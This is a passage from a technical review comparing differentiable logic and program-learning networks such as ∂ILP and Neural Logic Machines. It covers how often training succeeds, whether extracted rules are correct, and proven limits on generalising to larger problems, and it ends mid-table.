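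The most important comparison missing from the tests is with a graph neural network trained on the same problems as the NLM. A graph network also uses the same weights for every node, so it can run on graphs of any size. It would need only one round of messages between neighbours to compute "has a father" or "next to a red node". Without this comparison, the tests can't separate the benefit of the NLM's logical operations from the benefit of sharing weights across objects. A difference is most likely on tasks that involve pairs of objects linked through a third, such as "uncle".

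## How often does training find a perfect solution?

∂ILP and NLM both start gradient descent from random weights, and they reach a correct rule from some starting points but not from others. The perfect scores on larger problems come from the runs that succeeded. Every run succeeds on easy tasks, but on the hardest, about one in ten ∂ILP runs and two in ten NLM runs succeed.

### ∂ILP: 200 runs per task

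Evans and Grefenstette trained ∂ILP 200 times on each of their 20 symbolic tasks, and counted a run as successful if the weighted model was almost exactly right on new facts. All 200 runs succeeded on 11 tasks, including "less than", list membership and cyclicity. These are the other nine:

| Task | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Grandparent | 96.5% |
| Has at least two children | 95% |
| Graph colouring | 94.5% |
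| List length | 92.5% |
| Uncle | 70% |
| Next to a red node | 50.5% |
| Even numbers, inventing "plus two" | 48.5% |
| Buzz | 14% |
| Fizz | 10% |

"Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data" gives two success rates for the "buzz" task: 30 per cent in the discussion and 14 per cent in the table of results. Purgał and colleagues quote the 14 per cent figure.

Two of the 20 tasks are to learn which numbers are even, each with a different template. All 200 runs succeeded with the template that leads to an "odd" predicate, but fewer than half succeeded with the one that leads to "plus two", so the success rate depends on the template as well as the relation to be learned.

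The rates also come from one set of training settings. Evans and Grefenstette looked for settings that solved each of ten tasks in at least 5 per cent of runs, and then kept them fixed. Tuning for each task might have raised the lower figures.

There are few independent checks. The most thorough is the reimplementation by Purgał and colleagues, which used a generic template and a third as many training steps. They scored both the weighted model and the program extracted from it:

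| Task | Original, weighted model | Reimplementation, weighted model | Reimplementation, extracted program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected edge | 100% | 100% | 19% |
| Connectedness | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| List membership | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Has at least two children | 95% | 100% | 61% |
| Next to a red node | 50.5% | 90% | 46% |
| Cyclicity | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Grandparent | 96.5% | 0% | 0% |
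| List length | 92.5% | 0% | 0% |

On the first five tasks, the reimplemented weighted model did at least as well as the original, though its test was slightly looser, requiring correct answers rather than a tiny squared error. The extracted programs did much worse. On the last three tasks, nothing worked without the tailored template.

### The NLM and two related systems

Dong and colleagues trained the NLM ten times on each task and reported how many runs graduated, meaning that they reached the required training loss or passed the final exam. All ten runs graduated in sorting, six in path finding and four in the blocks world.

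Zimmer and colleagues compare these figures with those of their own Differentiable Logic Machine (DLM), which has the NLM's layers but uses readable logical operations, and those of dNL-ILP, which they ran with its developers' code. The table shows the percentage of ten runs that succeeded on the training problems.

| Task | NLM | DLM | dNL-ILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a father | 100 | 100 | 100 |
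| Has a sister | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Grandparent | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Uncle | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Maternal great-uncle | 20 | 70 | 0 |
| Next to a red node | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Path of at most 4 edges | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Path of at most 6 edges | 60 | 90 | 0 |
| Exactly 1 outgoing edge | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Exactly 2 outgoing edges | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The NLM column repeats the published figures, so it isn't a second measurement. ∂ILP has no column because Zimmer and colleagues had no code to run. They ran the NLM themselves on sorting, path finding and the blocks world, and its best runs again solved every test problem. This supports the scores but not the rates of 60 and 40 per cent.

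Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 56 per cent. When Dong and colleagues trained on families of up to 30 people instead of 20, the NLM's success rate for maternal great-uncles rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Their explanation is plausible, since small families contain few great-uncles to learn from, but chance could easily produce a difference of three runs. The DLM's 70 per cent on the same task may be partly due to its depth, because it had nine layers and the NLM had four.

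dNL-ILP never succeeded on six of the ten tasks. For "uncle" it gave the right answer for 97 per cent of pairs and still had no successful run. Zimmer and colleagues blame the very general form of its rules, which leaves too large a space to search. They also allowed it at most one auxiliary predicate, because its results got worse with more. Again, better settings might have helped.

Other outside users had similar trouble. In *Rule Learning by Modularity* (2022), dNL-ILP learned the target rule for vectors of fewer than 15 entries but produced no recognisable rules for longer ones. A public implementation of ∂ILP was also inadequate for the task.

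### Why runs fail

Evans and Grefenstette blame *local optima*. These are settings of the weights that no small change can improve, although a much better setting exists elsewhere. "Fizz" shows how one can arise. Here is how four programs that training might move between do on the training numbers, 0 to 6:

| Numbers the program accepts | Correct answers out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Only 0 | 5 |
| Every number (counting in ones) | 3 |
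| 0, 2, 4, 6 (counting in twos) | 4 |
| 0, 3, 6 (counting in threes) | 7 |

A learner that accepts only 0 can improve only by finding the recursive rule and both auxiliary predicates. If it finds the recursion first and counts in ones or twos, its answers get worse. This account is simplified because ∂ILP's loss measures weighted mixtures of programs, but it suggests why a run can settle on a partial answer.

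Sparse rewards also make it hard for the NLM to learn by trial and error. In the blocks world with 12 blocks, it chooses among 156 moves at each step and earns its main reward only if it reaches the target arrangement within 48 moves. A network with random weights will almost never do this, so it gets almost no information about which moves were good. In path finding, the step limit equals the shortest distance, so a single wrong turn loses the reward.

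### What raises the success rate

∂ILP's success rate depends heavily on the choice of operations. Averaged over the 20 tasks, 84 per cent of runs succeeded with the product as "and", 74 per cent with the Gödel version and 46 per cent with the Łukasiewicz version. When Evans and Grefenstette kept the product but merged old and new values by taking the larger one, the average fell to 77 per cent.

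The NLM deals with sparse rewards mainly through its sequence of lessons and exams. With two blocks there are only 6 possible moves and 8 chances to make them, so even random play often succeeds. The network then starts the three-block lesson with weights that already work for two. It also practises on problems it has failed, which make up half of its training problems in sorting and path finding and slightly less than half in the blocks world. Dong and colleagues say that training needs techniques like these and call for a simpler alternative, but they do not report success rates without them.

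Zimmer and colleagues measured the effect of three remedies. Each DLM operation selects its inputs with a softmax, and they first divide the weights by a number called the *temperature*. If two candidate inputs have weights of 1 and 0, their shares are 73 and 27 per cent at a temperature of 1, and 88 and 12 per cent at 0.5. Lowering the temperature during training therefore pushes each operation towards a single input. They also add random noise to the weights, so that the second-best candidate sometimes gets the larger share and training can show whether it works better. The third remedy, *dropout*, randomly switches off some connections during training. They reduce the noise and dropout as training proceeds.

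They then removed or changed these features one at a time and counted the runs whose extracted rules solved every test problem:

| Version of the DLM | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| No noise | 58% |
| Noise and dropout never fade | 68% |
| No dropout | 70% |
| Noise from a normal distribution | 80% |
| Full version, with noise from a Gumbel distribution | 95% |

They describe these figures as averages over five runs for each of the ten tasks, but 95 per cent of 50 runs is not a whole number. The 95 per cent equals the average of the DLM column in the earlier table, so it probably comes from ten runs per task. The gain from 58 to 95 per cent is too large for the discrepancy to matter much.

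Lowering the temperature during training conflicts with using a curriculum, because once each operation has settled on one input, gradient descent can hardly change that choice. A network that has settled in one lesson therefore has trouble learning the next. Zimmer and colleagues say this is why the basic DLM learned no readable strategy for path finding or the blocks world.

Failures can also serve as new training examples. Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, trained small networks on a single three-node graph to reverse its edges. A checker used the correct rule to search for a case that the network got wrong. Adding these cases to the training data raised the number of correct networks from five to eight out of ten.

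### Is it enough to keep the best run?

Evans and Grefenstette keep the run with the lowest training loss, which normally favours a model that has memorised the data. They say ∂ILP avoids this risk because it can only express rules that apply to all objects.

Repeating training until a run succeeds takes a modest amount of time if the success rate is not too low. At a success rate of 40 per cent, 6 runs give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. At 20 per cent it takes 14 runs, and at 10 per cent 29. Zimmer and colleagues measured about 23 minutes to train one NLM on the grandparent task. The maternal great-uncle task uses twice as many examples, so 14 runs might take ten or eleven hours on one graphics card.

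On harder tasks, even thousands of restarts can fail to find a correct program. Purgał and colleagues ran their own version of ∂ILP 10,000 times on the multiples-of-6 task, with only the three learned predicates it needs. Two runs produced a weighted model that passed the test, but neither yielded a correct program. With 50 predicates, 60 per cent of runs yielded a correct program. They estimate that about 5,000 runs with three predicates would have the same chance of success as a single run with 50.

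Restarting also helps only if a low training loss identifies a correct rule, and the reimplementation of ∂ILP shows that it may not. On the undirected-edge task, every weighted model fitted the training data, but only 19 per cent of the extracted programs were correct. An easy remedy is to run each extracted program on the training examples before accepting it. In 13 of the 15 tasks that fitted into memory, the same share of programs passed this check as passed the test.

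The other failure is more damaging to the argument. On the grandparent task, 3 per cent of runs produced a program that fitted the training data, and all of those programs failed the test. A user who kept the best run would have kept a rule that applied to all objects but was wrong. The same happened in 1 per cent of runs on the cyclicity task.

The problem grows when the learner has more predicates to work with. These are the results with 150 of them, in the version with one weight for each possible body atom:

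| Task | Program fits the training data | Program also passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 3 | 91% | 91% |
| Connectedness | 98% | 40% |
| Grandparent | 92% | 38% |
| Cyclicity | 90% | 19% |

Purgał and colleagues say that their system rarely overfits, which is true of multiples of 3 but not of the other three tasks. For cyclicity, only about one in five of the programs that fitted the training data was correct. ∂ILP therefore rarely overfits when a narrow template has already excluded most wrong programs, but writing such a template requires the user to know a good deal about the answer.

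An NLM has no template that excludes wrong rules such as the one for clear blocks, so it relies on the quantity and variety of its training data to avoid them. Dong and colleagues report perfect accuracy on larger problems but not how many of the graduated networks the figures cover, so the share of graduated networks that learned the right rule is unknown.

The closest evidence comes from Hara and Watanabe, who trained a different system on versions of the same ten tasks. They ran it ten times per task and tried to prove that each resulting network computes the intended rule on problems of every size. Of the 100 networks, 79 made no errors on any validation or test problem, and Hara and Watanabe proved 74 of these correct. They proved 4 of 10 correct for "uncle" and 2 of 10 for paths of at most 6 edges, while the NLM's graduation rates on these tasks were 9 and 6 of 10. The two systems were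 trained on different kinds of graph, so the gap does not show how many graduated NLMs were wrong.

Two of the five unproved networks had definitely learned a wrong rule. They were meant to recognise nodes with exactly one or exactly two outgoing edges, but their rules also required at least one node in the graph to be a colour other than red, so they fail on graphs whose nodes are all red. No test graph had exposed this. Hara and Watanabe found the error by reading the extracted formulas and building all-red graphs.

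## When is a network trained on small problems guaranteed to be right on larger ones?

Hara and Watanabe proved 74 networks correct for problems of every size, but they had to examine each network after training. A stronger guarantee would establish in advance that any network that fits the small problems is also right on larger ones. This requires that the network can compute the right answer at every size, and that every wrong rule it could learn instead fails on at least one of the small problems. Luo and colleagues studied both conditions for NLMs and related networks.

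### Breadth and the number of variables

An NLM's breadth limits how many variables its rules can use. Luo and colleagues work with first-order logic, the language of "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for all", and add counting phrases such as "there are at least three". With enough layers, an NLM of breadth B can compute any property that a formula in this language defines with at most B variables. An NLM of breadth B − 1 cannot compute some of these properties, however many layers it has. Counting requires a Reduce step that sums values. The original NLM, whose Reduce step takes maxima and minima, covers the formulas without counting.

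A formula can use the same variable for several objects in turn, so the number of variables can be smaller than the number of objects. This one is true of X if a red node lies three steps away:

```
there is Y:  edge(X,Y) and
   there is X:  edge(Y,X) and
      there is Y:  edge(X,Y) and red(Y)
```

The inner "there is X" can reuse X because the formula no longer refers to the original X. Two variables are therefore enough for a chain of any length that starts from one node. The grandparent rule still needs three because its conclusion is about both X and Y, so neither can be reused.

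Detecting a triangle also needs three variables, as in the earlier example of two separate triangles. Luo and colleagues trained networks to detect triangles in graphs of 10 nodes and tested them on graphs of 30. Networks that used maxima and had breadth 2 scored 51 per cent on the small graphs and 49 per cent on the large ones, no better than guessing. Those with breadth 3 scored 100 per cent on both.

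They also proved that a graph network that stores values for single nodes can compute exactly what an NLM of breadth 2 can, and that one that stores values for pairs of nodes matches an NLM of breadth 3. They then tested NLMs against graph networks, a comparison missing from Dong and colleagues' tests. On the "uncle" task, the best graph network with values for single nodes scored 94 per cent on families of 20 people and 66 per cent on families of 80. An NLM of breadth 3 scored 100 per cent on both, and so did a graph network with values for pairs. The advantage on this task came from representing pairs of people, and the NLM's logical design added no measurable benefit.

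Enough breadth does not ensure that training succeeds. With a fixed number of layers, an NLM of breadth 4 can detect four nodes that are all joined to each other. Luo and colleagues trained NLMs of this breadth to do so, but the networks scored between 82 and 84 per cent even on graphs of the training size, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Depth and the length of a path

Suppose a network has to decide whether a path of at most k edges joins two given nodes, S and T, in a graph. At breadth 2, the natural method is to start by marking S. In each round, the network marks every neighbour of a marked node, and after k rounds it checks whether T is marked. At breadth 3, the network can join paths as described earlier, so each round doubles the path length it covers.

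| Longest path | Rounds at breadth 2 | Rounds at breadth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 edges | 4 | 2 |
| 64 edges | 64 | 6 |
| 1,024 edges | 1,024 | 10 |

Each round takes two NLM layers at either breadth, so k = 64 takes 128 layers at breadth 2 and 12 at breadth 3.

Spreading the mark from both ends halves the number of rounds at breadth 2, and Luo and colleagues prove that no method does much better. They use a graph made of two separate lines of nodes. In one version, S and T are the two ends of the same line, and in the other they are ends of different lines. Information travels one edge per round, so with lines of 64 edges, what starts at S cannot meet what starts at T for about 32 rounds. Until then, every node in one version has a counterpart with identical values in the other, so the network has to give the same answer for both.

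The shallower network needs more computation because its breadth is higher. On 1,000 nodes, 12 layers of breadth 3 take about 12 billion operations, while 128 layers of breadth 2 take about 128 million. But the network of breadth 3 computes the answer for every pair of nodes at once.

A network with a fixed number of layers therefore cannot decide, in graphs of every size, whether a path of any length joins two nodes. At breadth 2, this follows from the two lines, because any given depth fails on a long enough line. At breadth 3, Luo and colleagues only conjecture that the depth must grow with the logarithm of the number of nodes. The depth must still grow at some rate at any breadth, because an NLM with fixed depth, fixed precision and maxima computes something that a single first-order formula could define. By a standard result in logic, no first-order formula defines connectedness in all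 finite graphs.

An NLM that repeats the same layer is not subject to this limit. Luo and colleagues trained one of breadth 3 on graphs of 10 nodes and let the number of repetitions grow with the logarithm of the graph's size. It was perfectly accurate at deciding whether a graph was connected on graphs of 10 nodes, and almost perfectly accurate on 80. The graphs were random, so they probably contained few very long paths.

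### When fitting the small problems is enough

Luo and colleagues' generalisation theorem applies to networks with *fixed precision*, which store every value in a fixed number of bits. The networks' Reduce step must also keep its results within a fixed set of values however many objects there are, as taking a maximum does but taking a sum does not. If some choice of weights gives the right answer on problems of every size, then there is a size N such that any network of the same design that makes no errors on any problem up to size N also makes none on larger problems.

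The proof depends on there being only finitely many different networks. There are (2^W)^(2^W) functions that take in W bits and return W bits, which is 256 for W = 2 and a 617-digit number for W = 8. This count does not depend on the number of objects. Every network that is wrong somewhere has a smallest problem size at which it fails. Let N be the largest of these sizes. A network that makes no errors on problems up to size N is therefore right on problems of every size.

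If a network could learn only the two earlier rules for clear blocks, N would be 3, the number of blocks in the smallest world where their results differ.

The theorem assumes that training covers every problem up to size N. A directed graph of 10 nodes has 90 possible edges, so there are 2^90 such graphs, or about 10^27. Treating graphs as the same when only the names of the nodes differ divides this by at most 3.6 million, which leaves more than 10^20. Dong and colleagues used at most 200,000 training examples for each of their graph tasks, so their training fell far short of the theorem's condition.

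The theorem also does not give the value of N, which can easily be larger than any training problem. A network with 14 layers of breadth 3 can represent both "a path of at most 100 edges" and "a path of at most 101 edges", if its layers are wide enough. These two rules agree on every graph with up to 101 nodes, so N is at least 102 for such a network.

For NLMs of breadth 3, no general method can calculate N from the size of the network. Logicians have proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order formula with three variables, whether the formula is true in some finite world. An NLM of breadth 3 can compute any such formula, and it then differs from a network that always answers "no" only in worlds where the formula is true. If we could calculate N, we could therefore decide whether the formula is true in some finite world by checking every world up to size N. With two variables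 the calculation is possible, because a formula that is true in some finite world is also true in one whose size is at most exponential in the formula's length.

Research on transformers, the networks behind language models, has reached similar conclusions about *length generalisation*, which means being right on strings longer than those in training. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) shows why a guarantee needs some limit on how complicated the rule to be learned may be. Suppose the task is to learn a finite list of strings, with no limit on the list. However long the training strings are, the list might contain a longer one.

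Even with such a limit, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length for transformers with two or more layers. The proof turns equations in whole numbers into transformers. To represent x · y = z, it uses strings with n copies of the letter x, followed by m blocks that each contain one y and n copies of z. The letter z then occurs n · m times, and a transformer can check by counting that all the runs of x and z have the same length. Combining several such checks gives a transformer that accepts a string only if it encodes a solution to the whole equation. No algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution, so none can calculate how long the strings must be to distinguish this transformer from one that rejects everything.

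This result concerns transformers whose attention, the step that combines information from different positions, becomes more precise as the input grows. If the precision stays fixed, Yang and colleagues show that a sufficient training length does exist, but it can be exponential in the size of the network. For example, a network needs only about 30 bits to store the threshold in the rule "accept strings with at least 2^30 copies of the letter a", but no string shorter than about a billion letters can distinguish that network from one that accepts nothing. They assume the learner gets every string up to the training length and fits them all, so these limits also apply to real training, which uses only a sample.

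A guarantee is easier to prove if it allows some errors. Suppose that a trained transformer and the correct one disagree on at most a fraction ε of random strings up to length K. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that, if K is large enough, they disagree on less than 3ε of random strings up to any greater length. The proof compares the two transformers with a simple machine that reads one letter at a time and cannot return to a state it has left. Each random letter may move the machine to a new state, so after enough letters it has almost certainly reached one it will never leave. Because the bound is an average over random strings, a transformer could meet it and still fail on rare inputs, such as the long carries on which most Neural GPUs failed.

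A well-matched design can also reduce the number of examples needed. In the Bellman–Ford method for shortest paths, every node stores the length of the shortest route found so far. In each step, it adds each neighbour's value to the length of the connecting edge and stores the smallest sum. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) proves that a small training set can restrict a network's weights so tightly that it approximates one such step on every graph of the kind considered. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) extends this to K steps, for a network with K layers that already takes minima over neighbours. The training set has only K + 1 graphs, each a simple path, and training penalises large weights.

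If training brings the total loss within ε of its lowest possible value, where ε is below one half, the network's estimate of any K-step distance x is off by at most ε(x + 1) for a graph of any size. With ε = 0.01 and whole-number edge lengths, rounding the estimate gives the exact answer for distances below 49. The network can therefore handle any number of objects, but it still performs only K steps of inference.

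### How small errors grow with the number of objects

An NLM that is only nearly right can get worse on larger problems even if its error rate per object stays the same. Suppose a network wrongly marks one object in 10,000 as having some property, and a later layer checks whether *there is* an object with this property. If no object has it, a single false mark makes the network answer yes. If the errors are independent, the chance of this for n objects is 1 − 0.9999^n. *For all* has the same weakness, since one object wrongly marked false changes the answer from yes to no.

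Transformers usually have the opposite problem, because they combine objects with a softmax, which gives every object a positive weight. If one relevant object scores 5 points higher than each of the n − 1 irrelevant ones, its weight is e^5 / (e^5 + n − 1), which shrinks as n grows.

| Objects | False "there is", with one wrong mark in 10,000 | Softmax weight of the relevant object |
|---|---|---|
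| 10 | 0.1% | 94% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.5% |

Sums can fail more abruptly. Luo and colleagues trained NLMs of breadth 3 on the grandparent relation in families of 20 people, and the versions using maxima and sums both scored 100 per cent. In families of 80, the version using maxima still scored 100 per cent, but the version using sums scored 36 per cent.

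Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Attention*, replace the softmax in a transformer with a maximum. The model adds each object's score to its value and takes the largest total, so irrelevant objects with low totals have no influence, however many there are. For five classification tasks, they trained this version and two softmax versions on the same short inputs, then tested them on longer ones. The scores below are F1 scores, which penalise missed positives and false positives.

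| Task | Standard softmax | Adaptive softmax | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the k-th smallest number | 3% | 17% | 68% |
| Find the outermost points of a set | 45% | 49% | 95% |
| Does some subset add up to a target? | 18% | 30% | 80% |
| Are two nodes of a graph connected? | 40% | 52% | 71% |
| Do three numbers add up to a target? | 81% | 80% | 82% |

The maximum did best on every task but never reached 100 per cent. It prevents dilution, but a single wrongly high total still determines the result, as in the "there is" example.

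### Checking every case of a recursive program

One way to prove a trained network correct on problems of any size is to break its work into steps of limited size and check every possible step. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* did this for the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, a network that carries out a procedure by calling subprograms, such as "add this column" or "move left". The network is trained on *traces*, which record every call in a correct run of the procedure.

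In the original version, one subprogram loops over all the columns of an addition, and the network's internal memory carries over from one column to the next. Longer numbers produce longer sequences of memory states, and nobody can check them all. Cai, Shin and Song changed the traces so that the subprogram adds one column, moves left and then calls *itself* for the remaining columns. The network resets its memory at every call, so each call takes a fixed number of steps. Two digits and a possible carry make 200 cases per column, plus a few for the end of the number. If the network handles all of them correctly and makes the next call at the right moment, then by induction it can add numbers of any length.

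For bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring numbers that are out of order, they trained on 100 traces of arrays with at most two numbers. For quicksort, which splits an array into smaller and larger numbers and sorts each part, four traces of five-number arrays were enough. The table shows how many of 30 random arrays of each length the trained networks sorted.

| Task and length | Without recursion | With recursion |
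|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort, 2 numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Bubble sort, 3 numbers | 6.7% | 100% |
| Bubble sort, 90 numbers | 0% | 100% |
| Quicksort, 7 numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Quicksort, 20 numbers | 30% | 100% |
| Quicksort, 70 numbers | 0% | 100% |

Bubble sort has three loops, and all three had to be made recursive. With only the outermost loop made recursive, the network sorted 23 per cent of the arrays of three numbers and none of the arrays of eight. On addition, the version without recursion also succeeded on numbers of up to 5,000 digits, but there was no proof that it would always do so.

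The proof compares the network with a correct program, and someone must work out every situation that can arise when that program runs. This was feasible because the network received only a few symbols or comparisons at each step. Cai, Shin and Song acknowledge that the method fails for inputs such as images of digits, which have far too many possible cases to check.

### Networks with a few discrete states

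*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) makes every step checkable by limiting what a graph network can store. After each step, every node and edge must be in one of a few fixed states. Each node receives a message from exactly one neighbour, which it selects by the neighbour's state. Numbers such as edge lengths are stored separately and used only to break ties between neighbours in equally important states. The network can change these numbers only by simple operations, such as moving a number along an edge and adding it to another.

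They trained the network on graphs of up to 16 nodes for six graph algorithms, including breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node. Training showed it the correct states after every step of the algorithm. It then made no errors on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes, for any of the six algorithms. An earlier graph network, the Pointer Graph Network, gave these results for breadth-first search, where every node has to identify the neighbour from which the search reached it:

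| Nodes in the graph | Nodes correct | Whole graphs correct |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 80 | 99.8% | 88.1% |
| 160 | 99.6% | 66.3% |
| 800 | 98.7% | 0.2% |
| 1,600 | 98.5% | 0% |

The discrete network's design makes it possible to prove the network correct, which the test result alone could not do. A node's next state depends only on its current state, the states of its edges and the one message it receives. These have finitely many combinations, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked all of them in their trained networks, along with how each node chooses its message. Every step matches the algorithm, so the networks are right on every graph, of any size, on which the algorithm is right. Without the discrete states, the same design did no better than the earlier networks.

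*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, September 2026) applied the idea to sorting. Insertion sort takes each number in turn and swaps it leftwards until the number to its left is no larger. The network was trained on sequences of 16 numbers and sorted every test sequence of 64 and of 128. The longer sequences test deeper inference as well as more objects, because each swap depends on those before it, and a random sequence of 16 numbers needs about 60 swaps while one of 128 needs about 4,060.

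They had to build in a good deal of knowledge about insertion sort:

- The network links each position only to its neighbours, which matches the swaps.
- It receives the result of every comparison between neighbouring numbers, so it never has to learn what "larger" means.
- Six predefined states mark the roles that a position can play, such as "the number now moving left".
- Training supplies the correct states and the correct order of the numbers after every step.
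- An extra training signal indicates at each step whether the current number has reached its place.

Without the last of these, the network sorted no sequences, even of length 16. The information was available, but the network did not learn to use it during training.

The paper doesn't report a proof that the network is correct for sequences of every length. The network decides whether a number has reached its place by applying a softmax to all the links in the sequence. In sequences much longer than 128, the weight on the one link that matters could become diluted and cause errors.

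### More steps for larger problems

These discrete networks run for as many steps as the algorithm takes, so their computation grows with the problem. Other designs also need computation to grow. Hashemi and colleagues prove that their transformer can carry out T steps of a broad class of optimisation methods, but their construction uses T layers and as many attention heads as the problem has nodes. The proof therefore gives a different network for each problem size and doesn't show that a single network would work for all sizes.

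Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues (2024), in *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*, measured how extra steps affect the differentiable neural computer, the network with an external memory that Dong and colleagues used for comparison. The network runs for some number of steps between reading a problem and answering, and earlier experiments had allowed at most 10. Shamshoum and colleagues increased the number in proportion to the size of the input. They trained networks to find shortest paths on graphs of up to 75 edges, then tested them on larger graphs. The network with 10 steps generalised poorly, and the one whose number of steps grew with the input did best. A large fixed number of steps did almost as well, but took four times as much computation to train.

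The network trained with 10 steps worked only when tested with roughly 5 to 15. The network trained with a growing number of steps improved until it had enough steps, then kept its answer when given more. However, some random starting points produced networks that did not keep their answer, and these generalised badly. Further training with a random number of extra steps repaired some of them. The extra steps made no difference on recalling the next item in a list, a task that needs little computation.

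### Does copying the steps amount to learning the rule?

∂ILP and the NLM usually learn from only the problem and the right answer. The networks in this section that are proven to work on larger problems also learned from the right result of every intermediate step. Those results came from running the correct algorithm, so the algorithm was known before training began. Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge this and use sorting only to study what makes a network follow a procedure faithfully.

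The networks still learn something. The training traces of Cai, Shin and Song often covered fewer cases than their final check, and the networks were right on the missing cases too. But the designers had already chosen the intermediate concepts, and choosing them is the hardest part for ∂ILP. In the "fizz" task, this would be like giving ∂ILP labelled examples of the two relations it had to invent. ∂ILP learned its "fizz" program from labelled answers alone, though few runs succeeded.

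Training a network on an algorithm's steps also does not ensure that it follows them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained a standard graph network on insertion sort, with the correct result of every step in its training data. Its error on the final answer fell quickly, while its error on the steps hardly changed. They then read off the answers implied by the network's internal values partway through. Of 64 sequences, 32 were already in order after 4 steps, although insertion sort finished none of them before step 14. The network had found another way to sort, which a test of only its final answers would have missed.

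Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried to train their discrete network without showing it the algorithm's intermediate steps, but only on breadth-first search. No run reached a perfect score, even on the validation problems. The best networks used their k states to number the nodes by distance from the start, so they worked up to distance k and failed beyond it. A correct solution needs only two states for nodes and two for edges. A network with so few states can represent far fewer wrong rules, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argue that if such a network scored perfectly on sufficiently varied problems, it would be right on graphs of any size.

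## Can the learned rules be read out as a program and checked?

∂ILP and the Differentiable Logic Machine (DLM) can turn their learned weights into a program. If the program is short, a person can read it and either prove it correct for problems of every size or find the kind of problem on which it fails. But the program can give different answers from the weighted model it came from. On the hardest decision tasks, training by reward alone did not produce a usable program.

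Dong and colleagues could only test their neural logic machines, and tests don't show how the machines perform on problems that the test generator never produces. Evans and Grefenstette say that one of the main attractions of inductive logic programming is that people can inspect and verify its programs.

### From weights to rules in ∂ILP

After training, Evans and Grefenstette keep every rule with a probability above 0.1. The exact threshold doesn't matter when one choice of rules has all the probability. They measure how far a run is from this ideal by the entropy of the probabilities, which is 0 in the ideal case and would be 8.9 bits if the 464 pairs of rules in the line problem were equally likely.

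When the probability is spread over several rules, the threshold can keep too many of them. Suppose that, in the even-number task, the auxiliary predicate has a probability of 0.85 of meaning "two more than" and 0.12 of meaning "one more than". In one step, the weighted model gives the link from 0 to 1 a value of only 0.12. The extracted program applies both rules without weights, so it counts up in ones and labels every number even.

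The threshold can also keep too little. If twelve equivalent definitions share the probability equally, each has about 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the program is empty. The success rates in the ∂ILP paper would not reveal either fault, because they cover only the weighted model. Purgał and colleagues found large gaps between the model and the extracted program on several tasks.

Tiwari, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data*, also measured the two separately, on data with wrong labels. They used a historical network of 15 Florentine families joined by 20 marriage ties. A mark starts at the Medici and can spread along the ties. Each tie has one candidate rule in each direction, which makes 40 rules. The learner sees labels for which families have the mark and has to choose a set of rules that explains them.

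They trained a learner in the style of ∂ILP, with one weight per rule, and rounded the weights to obtain a program. Its predictions were as accurate as those of their own method, but its programs were much worse:

| Share of labels flipped | Wrong facts, program from rounded weights | Wrong facts, their own method |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| 20% | 13.8% | 1.6% |

With 15 families, 13.8 per cent is about two families wrong per program.

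Their explanation is that many sets of rules have the same meaning, and the evidence is divided among them. The 40 rules can be switched on and off in about 1.1 trillion ways, but these produce only 4,104 different sets of marked families. In a smaller example with five students, B has been caught cheating, and cheating can spread between friends. B is friends with A and D, who are both friends with C, and C is also friends with F. The 1,024 sets of rules produce only 10 possible groups of cheats.

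Rounding the learned weights can turn correct predictions into wrong ones. Suppose all five students are labeled as cheaters, and C could have caught the habit from either A or D. The labels don't show which, so a learner might give each of these two rules a weight of 0.45. The formula that ∂ILP uses for merging values then gives C a value of 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.70, which correctly predicts that C cheated. Rounding sets both weights to 0, so the program predicts that C did not cheat. It also gets F wrong, because cheating could reach F only through C. Tiwari and colleagues avoid this by putting a weight on each possible outcome instead of each rule.

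Their rules concern particular families, so this doesn't test lifted rules, and the error rates don't carry over to ∂ILP. But ∂ILP's templates contain synonyms too. In the line problem, the second rule for q can have the body `p(X,Z), q(Z,Y)`, `q(X,Z), p(Z,Y)` or `q(X,Z), q(Z,Y)`, and all three give the same relation.

### Making an agent commit to its rules

Jiang and Luo (2019, *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*) also encountered the problem of spread weights when they extended ∂ILP from recognising relations to choosing actions. Their system, NLRL, receives a state as a set of facts, such as on(a,b). It derives values for action atoms, such as move(a,floor), and converts them into the probability of taking each action. The agent learns from rewards.

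NLRL gives each rule its own weight, the design that Evans and Grefenstette had abandoned. It merges the results of different rules with x + y − xy, which uses both values, whereas their version kept only the larger one. Weighting each rule separately requires fewer weights, and all the NLRL experiments fitted into 10 gigabytes of memory.

The obvious way to turn values into probabilities is to divide each value by the total. Jiang and Luo found that this led to "tricky policies", because an agent only has to make the good action's value larger than the others and has no reason to raise the weight of a rule towards 1. They instead use the values directly as probabilities when the total is below 1, and share the remainder equally among all the actions. In a world of four blocks and a floor there are 25 action atoms. If only one of them has a value above zero, its probability is:

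| Value of the one good action | Dividing by the total | Jiang and Luo's method |
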